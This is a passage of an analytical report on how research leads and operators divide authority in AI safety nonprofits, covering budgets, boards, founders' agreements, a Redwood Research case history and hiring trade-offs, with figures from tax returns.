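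Headcount is the clearest example. Suppose a research lead wants four new researchers, two for each of two projects, but the operator forecasts enough money for only two. The research lead still chooses which project to staff, but cannot fully staff both. An operator who wanted twelve months of runway instead of six might have ruled out both projects. LawAI wanted its operator to model the runway several years ahead and use the results to plan the organization's structure, so a financial assumption could affect hiring long before anyone discussed a particular candidate.

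Computing budgets can have a similar effect, although none of the nine advertisements lists them among the operator's duties. FAR.AI offers its research leads sizable budgets on a cluster it manages. If the operator sets the total, the research leads have to divide it, and a single large experiment may need special justification where ten small ones would not.

Grant applications commit an organization to particular work. SaferAI's COO would decide which funders to prioritize, and that choice can affect the research agenda, since a funder that cares mostly about evaluations is unlikely to pay for interpretability. The organization also promises results by a certain date, and the COO has to report on them. A research lead who loses faith in the project halfway through has to either renegotiate with the funder to drop it or finish work that no longer seems worthwhile. The operator can prevent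 some of this by writing broad proposals, if the funder will accept them.

Deadlines and progress reports are a subtler influence. FAR.AI sought a *Business Operations Manager* (2024) to help set the organization's goals and report key metrics to its leaders every week. In 2026, it told prospective research leads to expect projects with "unclear markers of progress or success". Such a project can look idle in weekly reports next to one that produces a new test result every few days. Good leaders will allow for this, and FAR.AI's may well do so.

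Some operators would set the timetable themselves. The *Chief of Staff* (2026) at Active Site, a nonprofit that studies how AI changes biological risks, would turn priorities into timelines and assign people to them. The chief of staff would also manage project budgets and help researchers run in-person studies, including recruiting and screening participants. These logistics can affect the science directly, because a study with too few participants may miss a real effect. The Center for AI Safety's *Chief of Staff* (2026) would have even more influence, "forcing decisions" at weekly executive meetings and sometimes making them on the president's behalf.

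A COO can influence the research agenda most directly by reviewing finished work, and SaferAI's advertisement for the role was unusually open about this. A COO who checks papers for fit with the strategy can object to a sound paper because it departs from what the organization has told its funders it is doing. The advertisement doesn't say whether the COO could stop such a paper or only comment on it. Even comments could affect the agenda, since researchers who expect an objection may choose a different project next time.

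Researchers also control some of the money. FAR.AI wanted its business operations manager to build budgeting and purchasing systems that would help department leads make their own decisions. Its research leads can also direct millions of dollars in grants to outside researchers who extend their agendas. That may be more than SaferAI expected its COO to raise in six months.

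## Who has the last word when the two disagree?

Legally, the board usually has the last word, because it can replace the chief executive. But few disputes reach the board, since it often meets only a few times a year and an argument over a hire or a contract usually has to be settled sooner. Between meetings the chief executive decides, so the outcome depends a lot on which of the two leaders holds that title and how much power comes with it.

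### Where the authority comes from

The best public evidence on nonprofits comes from Form 990, the annual return that most tax-exempt organizations in the United States file. It lists officers, pay and finances. According to FAR.AI's return for 2024, published by the data site Siviq, the organization had no members or shareholders, and nobody outside its board elected directors or had to approve the board's decisions.

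The chief executive can decide whatever the board has not reserved for itself. At FAR.AI, the board set the executive director's pay, and the executive director set everyone else's under the board's oversight. Gleave, as chief executive, therefore presumably set Berzins's salary, while Berzins had no formal say in Gleave's.

Reporting lines can weaken that mandate. A chief executive who does not manage the researchers, like Gross at Safe Superintelligence, has little power to order them to change projects.

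Signing rights determine who can commit the organization's money, for example by signing a lease or releasing a payment. A common arrangement lets each leader sign alone up to a set amount and requires both signatures above it. This gives the operator a veto over large purchases even when the research lead is chief executive. None of the organizations in the table of cases seems to publish its signing rules. In its 2024 return, FAR.AI named Berzins as its bookkeeper and Sawyer Bernath, an unpaid officer who worked about an hour a week, as its treasurer. Keeping the books lets an operator spot trouble early, but it doesn't by itself give them the power to stop a payment.

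Some rules bind both leaders. FAR.AI's page *We are committed to transparency* limits revenue from for-profit AI developers to 10 percent of the organization's total and requires "leadership" to approve every consulting engagement, but it doesn't specify which leader.

Funders can also take a decision away from both leaders by restricting a grant to a particular purpose or period. Donor restrictions covered 21 percent of FAR.AI's net assets at the end of 2023 and 66 percent a year later, or $14.8 million out of $22.5 million. That left Gleave and Berzins free to decide how to use only the other $7.7 million. At FAR.AI's 2024 rate of spending, the unrestricted money would have lasted less than 11 months, compared with about 31 months for all its net assets. Some restrictions may only have reserved money for a later year, and the return doesn't show what the donors specified.

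### What the records show about the pairs

The table combines tax returns with what the organizations have announced about their boards. The figures for METR include pay from related organizations.

| Organization | Research lead | Operator | Board seats |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAR.AI, 2024 | Gleave, president and chief executive, $229,331 | Berzins, COO, $182,641 | At most one of them; both now |
| METR, 2024 | Barnes, "CTO/CEO", $248,374 | Abele, "CEO/COO", $242,770 | Abele now; Barnes unclear |
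| Center for AI Safety, 2022 | Hendrycks, president, $119,465 | Zhang, co-founder, $0 | Unclear |
| Redwood Research, early return | Shlegeris, chief technology officer, $56,250 | Thomas, chief executive and president, $56,250 | Unclear |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Dario Amodei, chief executive | Daniela Amodei, president | Both |
| LawZero, 2026 | Bengio, co-president | Ramadori, co-president | Bengio only |

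FAR.AI had three voting directors in 2024, two of them independent, so only one of its two paid leaders can have had a vote, almost certainly Gleave. Berzins seems to have gained a vote when the board grew to its current five. LucidoData's *FAR AI INC* lists 2023 pay of $161,068 for Berzins and $143,628 for Gleave. Gleave earned more than Berzins the following year, and neither year's tax return explains why.

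The other new director on FAR.AI's current *Team* page is Bri Treece, the COO of the Center for AI Safety according to Cause IQ, a nonprofit database. Gleave, in turn, was an unpaid director of METR in 2024. Directors who run similar organizations can understand research disputes that many outsiders could not. But in such a small field, a director with no ties to either leader may be hard to find.

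METR, which is not in the table of cases, for a time had an operator of similar standing to its founder. According to METR's *Emma Abele*, a staff profile, Abele started working with Beth Barnes in March 2023 and helped turn Barnes's evaluation project into an independent nonprofit. An older version of the profile lists Abele as executive director and describes Abele as a former chief of staff who had taken on managing the team and now set strategy with Barnes. METR's *Sitemap* for 2024 includes an announcement of the appointment. Abele has been on leave since February 2025 but remains an adviser and board member, and METR's *Beth Barnes* lists Barnes as founder and chief executive. The top title therefore went to the operator and later back to the research lead.

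The titles with slashes come from *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*, ProPublica's summary of the 2024 return. The slashes probably mean that each leader held two titles during the year. Barnes and Abele earned almost the same amount, and two staff members earned more than either, so pay was a poor guide to authority.

Redwood's early tax return also shows equal pay, but for three people. ProPublica lists a COO, William Zito, who earned the same $56,250 as Thomas and Shlegeris. The treasurer, Holden Karnofsky, and the secretary, Paul Christiano, were unpaid. Summaries like this one list officers but don't show which of them could vote on the board.

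### Shares and vesting

Shareholders elect a company's directors, so they can have the last word over the board. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed before selling shares to the public, describes an unusual arrangement in which a single special share carries 50.1 percent of the votes on most shareholder matters. An entity that belongs to seven co-founders holds that share. Their voting power has little to do with ownership, since Dario Amodei's stake was only about 2 percent, according to Dina's *Anthropic plans supervoting shares for its founders* (2026).

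Any four of the seven founders can decide how to cast those votes (Wise, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Live*), so Dario and Daniela Amodei need two allies. If no majority agrees, the founders' special share votes in the same proportions as the public's shares (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). The special share disappears if fewer than three of the seven remain in the group for 90 days.

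At Anthropic, a separate trust whose trustees have no financial stake in the company elects most of the directors, so the founders cannot choose a majority of the board even if they all agree. Daniela Amodei, the operator, chairs the board that supervises Dario Amodei as chief executive, but the trust's directors can outvote both of them.

A co-founder does not necessarily share this power. Ben Mann has worked at Anthropic since January 2021 but is not in the voting group. Anthropic told Dina that it was "still fair" to describe him as a co-founder (*Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic*, 2026).

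Smaller companies use simpler arrangements. Luthien, an AI safety group with two founders, announced in 2026 that it was changing from a nonprofit to a public benefit corporation. Its founders hold shares with seven times the usual votes, which keeps investors from outvoting them but doesn't settle disputes between the two founders. The charter also allows an outside "mission guardian" director, who could break a tie, but the company has put off appointing one.

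Company founders usually earn their shares over several years, which is called vesting. Suppose two founders are each due half the shares, and one leaves after earning half of that allotment. The company takes back the unearned shares. If the other founder stays and earns the full allotment, that founder holds two-thirds of the founders' shares and can outvote the one who left. In a nonprofit, the departing founder's say depends on whether they also leave the board.

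### Ways to avoid deadlock

Advice for founders comes mostly from incubators, law firms and start-up guides, and is based more on experience than on data. The simplest arrangement is to give each founder a separate domain. *Working With Your Co-Founder* (2020), from the charity incubator Charity Entrepreneurship, recommends this because many decisions then need only one founder's approval. This speeds up decisions and makes it clear who is responsible for them.

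The founders can also name one person to decide when they cannot agree. Wires Law, a law firm, suggests making one founder the chair, with a deciding vote on everything or only on listed matters, such as hiring, debt or new contracts. It warns that such terms often appeal to neither founder, because each risks losing the power to block the other. A research lead and an operator could split the list, with the research lead breaking ties over research hires and the operator over debt.

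The founders can also agree on an outside tie-breaker. Charity Entrepreneurship suggests an adviser or advisory board that both trust, with the legal board as a last resort for major strategic decisions or severe conflict. An adviser's ruling works only while both founders are willing to accept it. Wires Law suggests adding a third director, who would have a vote. Apollo Research's independent "mission director" could break ties if Hobbhahn and Akin hold the other two seats. Apollo has planned for a possible expansion to six seats, including a second mission director, but a six-member board can tie.

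All of this is easier to arrange before the first serious disagreement, so Charity Entrepreneurship recommends a written founders' agreement. Its *How to Strengthen Your Co-Founder Relationship* warns that founders split up more often than people assume. Founders Journey's *Key Terms to Include in a Founders’ Agreement* recommends covering roles, decision rights, board seats, what each founder contributes, and vesting. It lists requiring unanimity on everything without a procedure for deadlock as a common mistake.

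Templates don't always solve this. The Startup for Startup (2024) template requires every founder's consent before a stake in the business idea goes to an outsider, but it covers deadlock and its possible solutions only in an endnote. Founders who only fill in the blanks could each end up with a veto and no way to end a dispute.

For a company, vesting covers a large part of the exit terms. Nonprofit co-founders would have to write their own terms, such as how much notice to give, whether the departing founder resigns from the board, and who takes over the relationships with funders. No organization in the table of cases seems to have published such an agreement.

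### An invented example: $400,000

In this invented example, a twelve-person nonprofit spends $250,000 a month and has $1.5 million, enough for six months. A donor unexpectedly gives it $400,000 with no conditions. The research lead wants to spend all of it on computing for one project, and the operator wants to keep it in reserve, which would extend the runway to 7.6 months.

If the research lead is chief executive, the organization buys the computing. The operator can show the forecast, argue for caution and negotiate a contract that allows for early cancellation. Appealing to the board over the chief executive's head would be drastic for the sake of 1.6 months. But if the board has to approve any large purchase outside the budget, it will hear the operator's case without the operator having to appeal.

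Suppose the research lead wants to spend a donation on computing for a new project, and the operator wants to save it. If the operator is chief executive, the money goes into reserve. The research lead still controls the agenda on paper, but can run the project only by taking computing away from another one. The operator has therefore changed what the organization studies, even if they have no opinion about the project's merits. The research lead still has informal power, because donors gave the money largely for the research, and a research lead who is overruled too often may leave.

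When two heads have equal authority and neither can spend money alone, deadlock favours whoever prefers to do nothing. If the research lead wants to spend money and the operator wants to keep it, the money stays in the bank while they argue, so the operator gets their way unless the research lead wins over the board. If the operator wanted to spend it on a larger office and the research lead objected, the research lead would have the advantage.

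Waiting also costs money. Suppose the board next meets in three months and two researchers can do little until the computing arrives. The organization spends an average of $250,000 a year per person, so the delay could waste up to $125,000, almost a third of the sum in dispute.

When the board does meet, the outcome depends on who sits on it. If it consists of the two heads and one outsider, the outsider decides. With three outsiders, as at FAR.AI, each head needs two of them. If only the research head has a seat, as at LawZero, the operator needs someone else to vote for keeping the money. An outside director who cannot judge the project may choose a certain 1.6 months over an uncertain experiment.

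Charity Entrepreneurship's suggestion to run a small test could help here. The organization could spend $100,000 on a first experiment and keep $300,000, which would still add 1.2 months of runway. This works only if a small experiment can provide useful evidence about the large one, which is for the research lead to judge.

### Can research and operations be separated?

Co-founders can divide authority over many decisions by domain. An operator can choose a payroll provider without affecting the research, and a research lead can choose a statistical method without affecting the accounts. But the $400,000 decision affects both the budget and the research agenda, so if an agreement gave "research" to one founder and "money" to the other, each could claim the right to make it.

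Real organizations face the same overlap. FAR.AI spent $1.9 million on information technology in 2024, which was 22 percent of its total spending and more than the $1.6 million it paid in wages to staff below its top leaders. Much of the technology spending was probably on computing for research. METR's 2024 advertisement for a head of operations listed fundraising, a "governance overhaul" and setting up new teams, possibly including one to carry out evaluations. Someone who helps set up an evaluations team also helps decide what research the organization can do.

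The leaders can settle some of these conflicts in advance by asking the board to set a minimum runway and letting the research lead spend any money beyond it. The invented organization would buy the computing if the minimum were six months and save the money if it were eight. The two may disagree just as strongly about the minimum, but they can have that argument before either knows which project is at stake.

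## What happened at Redwood Research?

Redwood Research, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, has discussed its mistakes more openly than almost any other AI safety organization. It started in 2021 with a plan to grow very fast, changed its research agenda several times, shrank to about two people, and then grew again under different leadership. Buck Shlegeris, a co-founder, and Ryan Greenblatt, who joined at the end of 2021 and is now chief scientist, discussed much of this history in *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*, which was released in January 2026 and runs almost four hours. The other main sources are a public question-and-answer session from 2021, an anonymous critique from 2023 with the replies to it, and tax returns. Nate Thomas, the first chief executive, replied to the critique but did not take part in the podcast, so the longest account comes from the research side.

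### A plan to double every six months

When Redwood Research took questions on the Effective Altruism Forum in October 2021, it had ten staff. Thomas was chief executive, Shlegeris was chief technology officer, and Bill Zito was both chief operating officer and a software engineer. Of the three, only Thomas sat on the board. The other two members were the alignment researcher Paul Christiano and Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, which became Redwood's main funder.

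Redwood planned to collect project ideas from alignment researchers across the field, hire people to carry them out, and give those people managers and operational support. This made Redwood's ability to execute projects at least as important as its own ideas. It also made fast hiring look sensible, since more staff could take on more projects.

The leaders wanted to double the technical staff every six months, which would have taken it from about six people in mid-2021 to 96 by mid-2023. They managed the first doubling by January 2022 and, if interns count, nearly managed the second, reaching about 20 people that summer. Shlegeris now calls the plan "foolish" but remembers that it was attractive because funding was plentiful, talented people wanted to work on AI safety, and few organizations could employ them.

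According to Greenblatt, Thomas and Shlegeris made most of the decisions about hiring and expansion until about early 2023. So the research lead was as involved in planning growth as the chief executive was.

Redwood had some idea of the risks. In the 2021 session, it named its likely bottlenecks as hiring people who could lead machine-learning research, finding good enough projects, and keeping the organization functional as it grew. When asked to imagine that it had failed by 2027, it suggested it might have been "incompetent at organizing research projects". It also said that founding a lab like Redwood took general competence at setting up an organization, knowledge of machine learning and alignment, and an aptitude for management.

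### The agenda changes

Redwood's first big project was on adversarial training, which involves finding inputs that make a model misbehave and training the model on them. The model had to continue snippets of fan fiction without describing an injury. The whole staff worked on the project at first, but later only four people did. The method made the system somewhat more robust but fell well short of the near-perfect reliability Redwood wanted. The team at first presented the results too favourably and later published a correction. Shlegeris said Redwood had felt pressure to look strong because it was competing with Anthropic for staff.

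In late 2021, before the limits of this work were clear, the leaders split the organization between adversarial training and interpretability. The podcast Clearer Thinking described Shlegeris as leading the interpretability research while he was chief technology officer. He had wanted to work on interpretability partly because it suited someone good at mathematics and abstract concepts. He later thought this was a poor reason to choose an agenda, because interpretability needed simple experiments more than new mathematical ideas. This mistake does little harm when a research lead works alone, but by then Redwood was hiring people to work on the agenda.

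By December 2022, Redwood's own tests had convinced Shlegeris and Greenblatt that many published explanations of how models worked captured much less than the two had thought. During a week's break in an interpretability training programme that Redwood was running, Shlegeris walked around the empty classroom wondering whether the field deserved so much of Redwood's effort. The anonymous critics later wrote that the programme had temporarily brought in 30 to 50 junior people, many without enough guidance, for research that Redwood did not intend to continue for more than another six months. The critics' account fits well with Shlegeris's, and together they show that Redwood had recruited dozens of people for an agenda its leaders were losing faith in.

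Redwood's training programmes also benefited other organizations. In reply to the critique, a member of ARC Evals, the project that became METR, said that three of its employees had come through Redwood's programmes.

### The 2023 critique and the replies

The critique appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum in March 2023. Its anonymous writers said they had spent at least 50 hours on it and had shown Redwood a draft. Some of their claims rested on confidential conversations that outsiders cannot check, but Redwood's leaders have since confirmed many of the critique's claims about growth.

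The critics counted just over $21 million in funding, $20 million of it from Open Philanthropy. About $14 million was for Redwood's own work, and the rest was for Constellation, which Redwood ran at the time. The FTX Future Fund, a charity tied to the cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022, had granted another $6.6 million, but Redwood never received the money.

According to the critics, Redwood's research staff varied between 6 and 15 over two years, and around ten people left, some of them in several rounds of layoffs. The critics blamed at least two disruptive changes of agenda partly on a shortage of senior machine-learning researchers. They said the most experienced one had spent four years at OpenAI and that Shlegeris had little background in machine learning. They thought Redwood would have spotted weak projects earlier if it had sought wider advice before hiring. They also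 estimated that 25 to 30 percent of Redwood's spending went to expanding projects before it had an agenda it was confident in, which would be $3.5 million to $4.2 million if the estimate applied to the whole $14 million.

The critics also described trial periods of up to four months, frequent burnout and dismissals with little warning. Redwood disputed the critics' claim that its leaders did not prioritize work culture. One commenter said they learned from an automated email that a short contract had ended early, and could not get a reply from several staff. After talking to Shlegeris, the commenter attributed this to poor communication. An operator is usually responsible for preventing problems like these.

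In a public reply, Thomas accepted the main point about growth, calling scaling too quickly Redwood's most important error and saying it had led to other organizational mistakes and strained inexperienced managers. Thomas wrote that the underlying problem was that Redwood had hired people before working out precisely what kind of research output it wanted or showing that it could produce that output reliably. Karnofsky and Ajeya Cotra, both of Open Philanthropy, had warned Thomas about this several times, but Thomas had worried that waiting for more clarity would slow learning and give fewer people a chance to contribute.

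Thomas rejected other parts of the critique. The critics had called the failure of the adversarial training project unsurprising because hundreds of researchers had failed at similar things. Thomas answered that Redwood had reviewed the literature and consulted experts before starting. Thomas also thought the critics had undervalued Redwood's best work, a method for testing whether an explanation of a model's behaviour is right.

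Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor who had advised Redwood, objected that the critics' standard would make any ambitious research programme look bad, especially early on. Failures are easy to explain in hindsight, and people had also advised him against several projects that later succeeded. But he agreed that Redwood could have noticed sooner that its approach wasn't working. That criticism is more useful to a pair of leaders because, although they can't predict which ambitious projects will fail, they can decide how many people to hire before finding out.

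Steinhardt also defended Shlegeris as a stronger researcher than most people with doctorates in machine learning, very good at conceptual work but weaker at experiments. He thought Shlegeris would do best when paired with a good experimental researcher or after gaining more experimental experience. Some of the critics said Steinhardt's defense had changed their minds about Shlegeris.

Another commenter thought the complaint about senior staff was hard to act on, because such people were among the scarcest in the field. Redwood had come close to hiring two of them. Shlegeris recalled serious talks with Ethan Perez, who went to Anthropic, and Rohin Shah, who stayed at Google DeepMind. He believed that either would have made the larger staff work much better. Greenblatt was less sure, because Perez knew less about running experiments in 2022 than he does now and would have had to push Redwood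 in the right direction. The near-hires show that Redwood's leaders knew they lacked senior staff, but not that hiring them would have been enough.

### From twenty people to two

Redwood was already shrinking when the critique came out. Some people left because their positions were temporary or their projects had ended. Shlegeris described many of the other departures as a mixture of people wanting to leave and Shlegeris wanting them to. Around early 2023, Greenblatt learned more about how the organization was run and argued for a smaller staff. Thomas and Shlegeris came to agree that they had too many people.

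Redwood had four full-time staff when it wrote its first paper on AI control, late in 2023. AI control is the study of how to use AI systems safely even if they try to work against the people in charge. Two or three people at a time worked on the paper for about four months, and it gave Redwood the research agenda it is now best known for.

Redwood's smaller staff probably helped, but it wasn't the only reason the project went quickly. Greenblatt credited the speed partly to having a few people who took full responsibility for the project. He and Shlegeris had also learned from two years of mistakes, and Shlegeris thought they had been lucky to find a convenient experimental set-up. The follow-up paper took 16 or 17 months even though Redwood was still small, partly because people kept joining and leaving the project.

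After the first control paper, the leaders seriously considered closing Redwood and taking jobs at AI companies, where they could put their methods into practice. When employees asked how secure their jobs were, the leaders could not reassure them. The uncertainty made it harder to keep people and gave the leaders less reason to hire. Eventually only Shlegeris, Greenblatt and Fabien Roger still worked on the core research, and then Roger went to Anthropic. Siviq's summary of the 2024 tax return lists Roger as technical staff until July of that year.

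Redwood took in only $22,100 in 2024 and spent $2.92 million, according to ProPublica's *Redwood Research Group Inc*. Its $6.56 million in assets would have lasted about 27 months at that rate. By mid-2025, when Shlegeris and Greenblatt recorded their conversation, Redwood had grown back to 12 full-time employees and planned to hire more.

### Two organizations

Thomas was chief executive of Redwood for two years and then ran Constellation, while Shlegeris took over at Redwood. Constellation's research centre now belongs to the Constellation Institute, an independent nonprofit. Redwood needed a few people who could choose and carry out experiments, whereas Constellation needed people to run a building, events and training programmes for other organizations. Zito may also have moved into running Constellation, since a commenter who signed as Bill and gave a Redwood email address said in 2023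 that he helped to run it.

None of the three original leaders now runs Constellation. Its current team page lists Nicole Ross as interim chief executive and names more than thirty staff, but not Thomas or Zito. Thomas is a former chief executive and now an adviser, according to a profile on The Org, a site that publishes organization charts. Redwood Research's profile of Thomas still gives the old job.

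Shlegeris is Redwood's chief executive and, according to its team page, also does research and writing. Greenblatt is chief scientist and earned $322,610 in 2024, compared with $283,465 for Shlegeris. The two come close to the combination Steinhardt recommended, since Shlegeris describes Greenblatt as a strong engineer who is especially good at the tedious parts of machine-learning work. Redwood has replaced a pair that divided research and management with two researchers, and its 2024 return lists no operator of equal rank among its leaders.

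Thomas still has some authority over Redwood as chair of its board. After Cotra left in August 2024, the directors listed on the return were Thomas, Ammon Bartram and Shlegeris, who had no vote in 2021. If the two founders disagreed on a matter before that board, Bartram would have the deciding vote.

### Was the pairing to blame?

Redwood is a poor test of what happens when an operator cannot judge research. Thomas has a doctorate in physics and has published on machine learning, condensed matter physics and quantum gravity. Zito wrote software as well as running operations. The leaders lacked experience managing a research organization and running machine-learning projects, which a physics doctorate does little to provide.

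Thomas and Shlegeris seem to have agreed too easily, and there is no public evidence that they fell out. Both wanted to grow quickly, and both now give much the same explanation of why it went wrong, although their accounts are not independent. A second leader can only check the first if the two sometimes disagree, and at Redwood the strongest objections came from outside the pair, first from Karnofsky and Cotra and later from Greenblatt.

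Karnofsky and Christiano could together have outvoted Thomas on the board, but there is no sign that they tried to stop the growth. Karnofsky's employer was paying for most of Redwood's work, and Christiano had proposed one of the first projects and thought the move into interpretability was reasonable.

Shlegeris advises other founders to work out what they really want to do and be good at before hiring many people. A pair could turn this into a rule, for example by letting the operator open new positions only after the research lead has a successful project to build on. But such a rule might not have helped Redwood, because its leaders believed the adversarial training project had gone well in late 2021, as Redwood completed its first doubling.

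## What goes wrong when the operator lacks research judgment?

An operator who cannot judge research may turn away good researchers, keep paying for a failed project, hire people before there is useful work for them, or promise a funder the wrong research. No AI safety organization seems to have publicly blamed its troubles on such an operator, so the case for worrying depends mostly on reasoning about how each failure would happen. The nearest evidence comes from forum arguments, universities and ordinary workplaces.

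### Weak screening of researchers

An operator or a recruiter often does the first screening of job applicants. Someone who can't judge research has to rely on signals such as a famous university, a long list of publications or a confident cover letter. These are only loosely related to research ability, so the shortlist ends up with more weak applicants and fewer strong ones. The research lead interviews only the people on the shortlist and never finds out which strong applicants were rejected.

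A hypothetical example shows how much this can matter. Suppose 100 people apply and 10 of them are strong. A good screener passes 80 percent of the strong applicants and 20 percent of the weak ones, while a poor screener passes 60 percent of the strong and 40 percent of the weak. The research lead then spends three hours on each applicant who passes.

| | Good screener | Poor screener |
|---|---|---|
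| Strong applicants passed, out of 10 | 8 | 6 |
| Weak applicants passed, out of 90 | 18 | 36 |
| Length of shortlist | 26 | 42 |
| Share of shortlist that is strong | 31% | 14% |
| Research lead's time | 78 hours | 126 hours |

The poor screener's shortlist is only a little better than the original pile, in which 10 percent of candidates were strong. If the research lead has time for only five interviews and picks people from the shortlist at random, the chance that none is strong is 13 percent with the good screener and 44 percent with the poor one.

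Good interviews only partly make up for poor screening. Suppose the research lead interviews everyone who gets through the screen, and again passes 80 percent of the strong candidates and 20 percent of the weak ones. The final group is 64 percent strong if the good screener chose the interviewees and 40 percent strong if the poor one did.

Most of the difference comes from letting weak applicants through, because they outnumber the strong ones nine to one. A screener who passed 80 percent of the strong applicants and 40 percent of the weak ones would produce a shortlist that was 18 percent strong. Passing 60 percent of the strong and 20 percent of the weak would raise that to 25 percent. But later interviews can't recover strong applicants who were rejected at screening.

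The example assumes everyone agrees on who is strong. In the comments on Kidd's *AI safety undervalues founders*, people who knew MATS well disagreed about whether its participants were getting better or worse. Kidd reported that the programme had accepted 33 percent of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3 percent in summer 2025, and that mentors' ratings, job placements and scores on a coding test had all risen. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organization behind the forum LessWrong, thought the typical participant had obviously got worse. He said half the participants could not really explain why AI might threaten humanity's survival, which Kidd denied. He also argued that a falling acceptance rate proves little when more applicants are trying to game the selection.

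A participant in both the fourth and eighth rounds guessed that quality had fallen slightly, but remembered more very incompetent people in the fourth. Kidd and Habryka were partly measuring different things. Kidd counted skill at running experiments, which most MATS mentors wanted, while Habryka cared more about strategic understanding. An operator without research judgment would have to adopt one of these definitions of quality without knowing which suited the organization's agenda.

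### Slow projects and dead ones

An operator who lacks research judgment can struggle to tell a slow project, which will still answer its question, from a dead one, which won't however much the organization spends on it. The accounts don't help, because both projects are late and over budget. When the operator asks the research lead, the lead sincerely explains the delay and expects progress soon, and three months later they have the same conversation. The operator may keep believing the lead and fund a dead project for years, or stop believing the lead and cancel a project that needed another two months.

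Missed deadlines do little to help an operator tell a slow project from a dead one. Suppose both are equally likely, and that 70 percent of slow projects and 90 percent of dead ones miss their six-month milestone. A miss then raises the chance that the project is dead only from 50 to 56 percent. Someone who can interpret the results has better evidence, such as the method failing even on an easy version of the problem.

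Greg Brockman, who co-founded OpenAI, described examples of both kinds of confusion there in *How I became a machine learning practitioner*. In 2018, a bot OpenAI was training to play the video game Dota lost two games at The International, the game's biggest tournament, and most observers thought the method had reached its limit. Brockman recalled that the team's measurements showed the bot was close to success and mostly needed more training. The following April, it beat the reigning world champions.

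A year before those losses, Brockman had tried to train a neural network to imitate human Dota players. Progress was slow, and colleagues remarked on how hard that kind of problem was. Brockman told them the delay probably had more to do with his own inexperience. Small bugs had been corrupting the results, and he wasn't always sure which version of the code had produced them. The bot briefly used some of his code, but a colleague soon got better results without it. Even people who understood the field had been too quick to blame the difficulty of the problem, and an operator who read only the progress reports would probably have done no better.

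### Growth before the research is clear

Headcount and money raised are easy to measure, so an operator who can't judge the research may treat them as progress. When a grant arrives, the operator hires more researchers. They need projects, so the research lead starts some before knowing whether the agenda works. Supervising the new researchers takes up the time the lead would have used to find out. The extra salaries also mean the organization has to raise money again sooner, and by then changing the agenda may mean layoffs.

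Suppose a research lead works 40 hours a week and spends four hours supervising each researcher. Growing the team from three researchers to eight cuts the lead's remaining time from 28 hours to eight. The organization is then spending far more on an agenda that its lead has almost no time to question.

A research lead who wants the organization to grow can make the same mistake, as Redwood's research lead did. An operator with research judgment might at least object that there are too few good projects to justify the hiring.

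Some people in the field also want faster growth. In his post, Kidd called for AI safety to become 10 to 100 times larger in eight years. By his figures, the number of researchers put to work was growing 25 percent a year, which would multiply it about sixfold in that time. Tenfold growth would require about 33 percent a year. Kidd complained that funders had sometimes deliberately held back young organizations and made founders less confident of support for ambitious plans.

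A commenter whom Kidd called Jeremy replied that such gains are easy to overestimate, because new people tend to drift from the important problem to an easier but useless one. Jeremy accused MATS of this, then called the accusation low-effort and added that MATS was the most impressively well-run organization Jeremy had encountered. If Jeremy was right about both, excellent operations did not correct a poor choice of research problems.

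### Promises that bend the agenda

A grant proposal has to describe results that a funder can picture. An operator without research judgment will tend to promise results that are easy to count, such as five new tests for dangerous abilities in AI models. The research lead might have proposed a less easily counted goal, such as finding out whether such tests predict how a model behaves once people are using it. After the grant arrives, the five tests go into the budget, the hiring plan and the reports, so the organization is still committed to delivering the other three even if the first two measure nothing useful.

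The operator may not see the risk in such a promise, because the risk depends on how likely the research is to work. The research lead may notice it while reading the draft, but by then the deadline could be the next day and the organization could have little runway left.

One commenter on Kidd's post argued that founders of AI safety nonprofits are especially exposed to this kind of pressure. An ordinary start-up learns from its customers whether its product is any good, while a nonprofit gets most of its feedback from funders, AI companies and what carries prestige in the San Francisco Bay Area. The commenter predicted, without a count of organizations to support it, that founders who mainly want to build large organizations would drift towards whatever those groups like. The commenter had more hope for founders who leaned towards research and had some judgment of their own.

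The forum post *If you want there to be more great organisations* similarly criticizes schemes that help founders get money. It argues that the field is short of people with a deep understanding of an important area and a vision for a project. Help with funding can make founders look better prepared than they are. A capable operator could also make a weak research plan look stronger than it is, since good budgets and prompt reports make any organization more convincing.

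### Do founders need to understand the field?

Kidd, who helps run MATS and acknowledged a conflict of interest, argued in the post that AI safety gives founders too little status compared with researchers. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, disagreed most sharply in the comments. He thought founders needed experience in the field, because they constantly have to judge what is best, have no mentors to defer to, and often get no clear sign when they are wrong. He was happy for people without much AI safety expertise to found organizations with people who had it, but he struggled to think of an organization that had gone well without at least one highly experienced and competent co-founder.

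Another commenter asked whether Apollo had started with anyone that experienced. Someone answered that Akin, the COO, was highly experienced and had joined soon after it started. Someone then pointed out that Nanda had meant experience in AI safety, and that Akin's LinkedIn profile showed none.

That objection seems right, so whether Apollo is a counterexample depends on its research founders' experience. According to his forum profile (mariushobbhahn), Hobbhahn had been doing a doctorate in machine learning, working part-time at the research group Epoch and doing independent safety research. This is real experience in the field, but perhaps less than Nanda had in mind, in which case Apollo counts against his rule. Either way, Hobbhahn and Sharkey supplied research judgment at the top, so Apollo is not an example of an organization that did well without it.

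Kidd replied to Nanda that founding, like research, is best learned by doing. Nanda had relatively few papers and little mentoring experience when Kidd first approached him about mentoring at MATS, but Kidd now considered him one of the most effective mentors and researchers in the field. Kidd also thought that pairing strong operational and technical people was a good way to start many organizations, although in a small start-up "everyone typically contributes to everything".

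Another commenter insisted that founders should deeply understand the area they work in, and that being good at founding wasn't enough. Kidd agreed, and added that strong researchers should found research start-ups. But he thought founders working on training programmes, advocacy or products could learn on the job. The commenter replied that advocates have to understand the arguments for what they advocate. Kidd conceded that the best founders of training programmes had done similar work before, but suspected that the bar might be surprisingly low.

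Shlegeris held a similar view to Nanda's. He thought it natural for the chief executive of an AI safety organization to spend a lot of time thinking about the research, because research is often the organization's product and talented researchers are a key input. Habryka thought it mattered even more in AI safety than in business for leaders to have their own understanding of the problem, because there is no market to correct them. He thought MATS's biggest problem was that almost none of its staff were great researchers.

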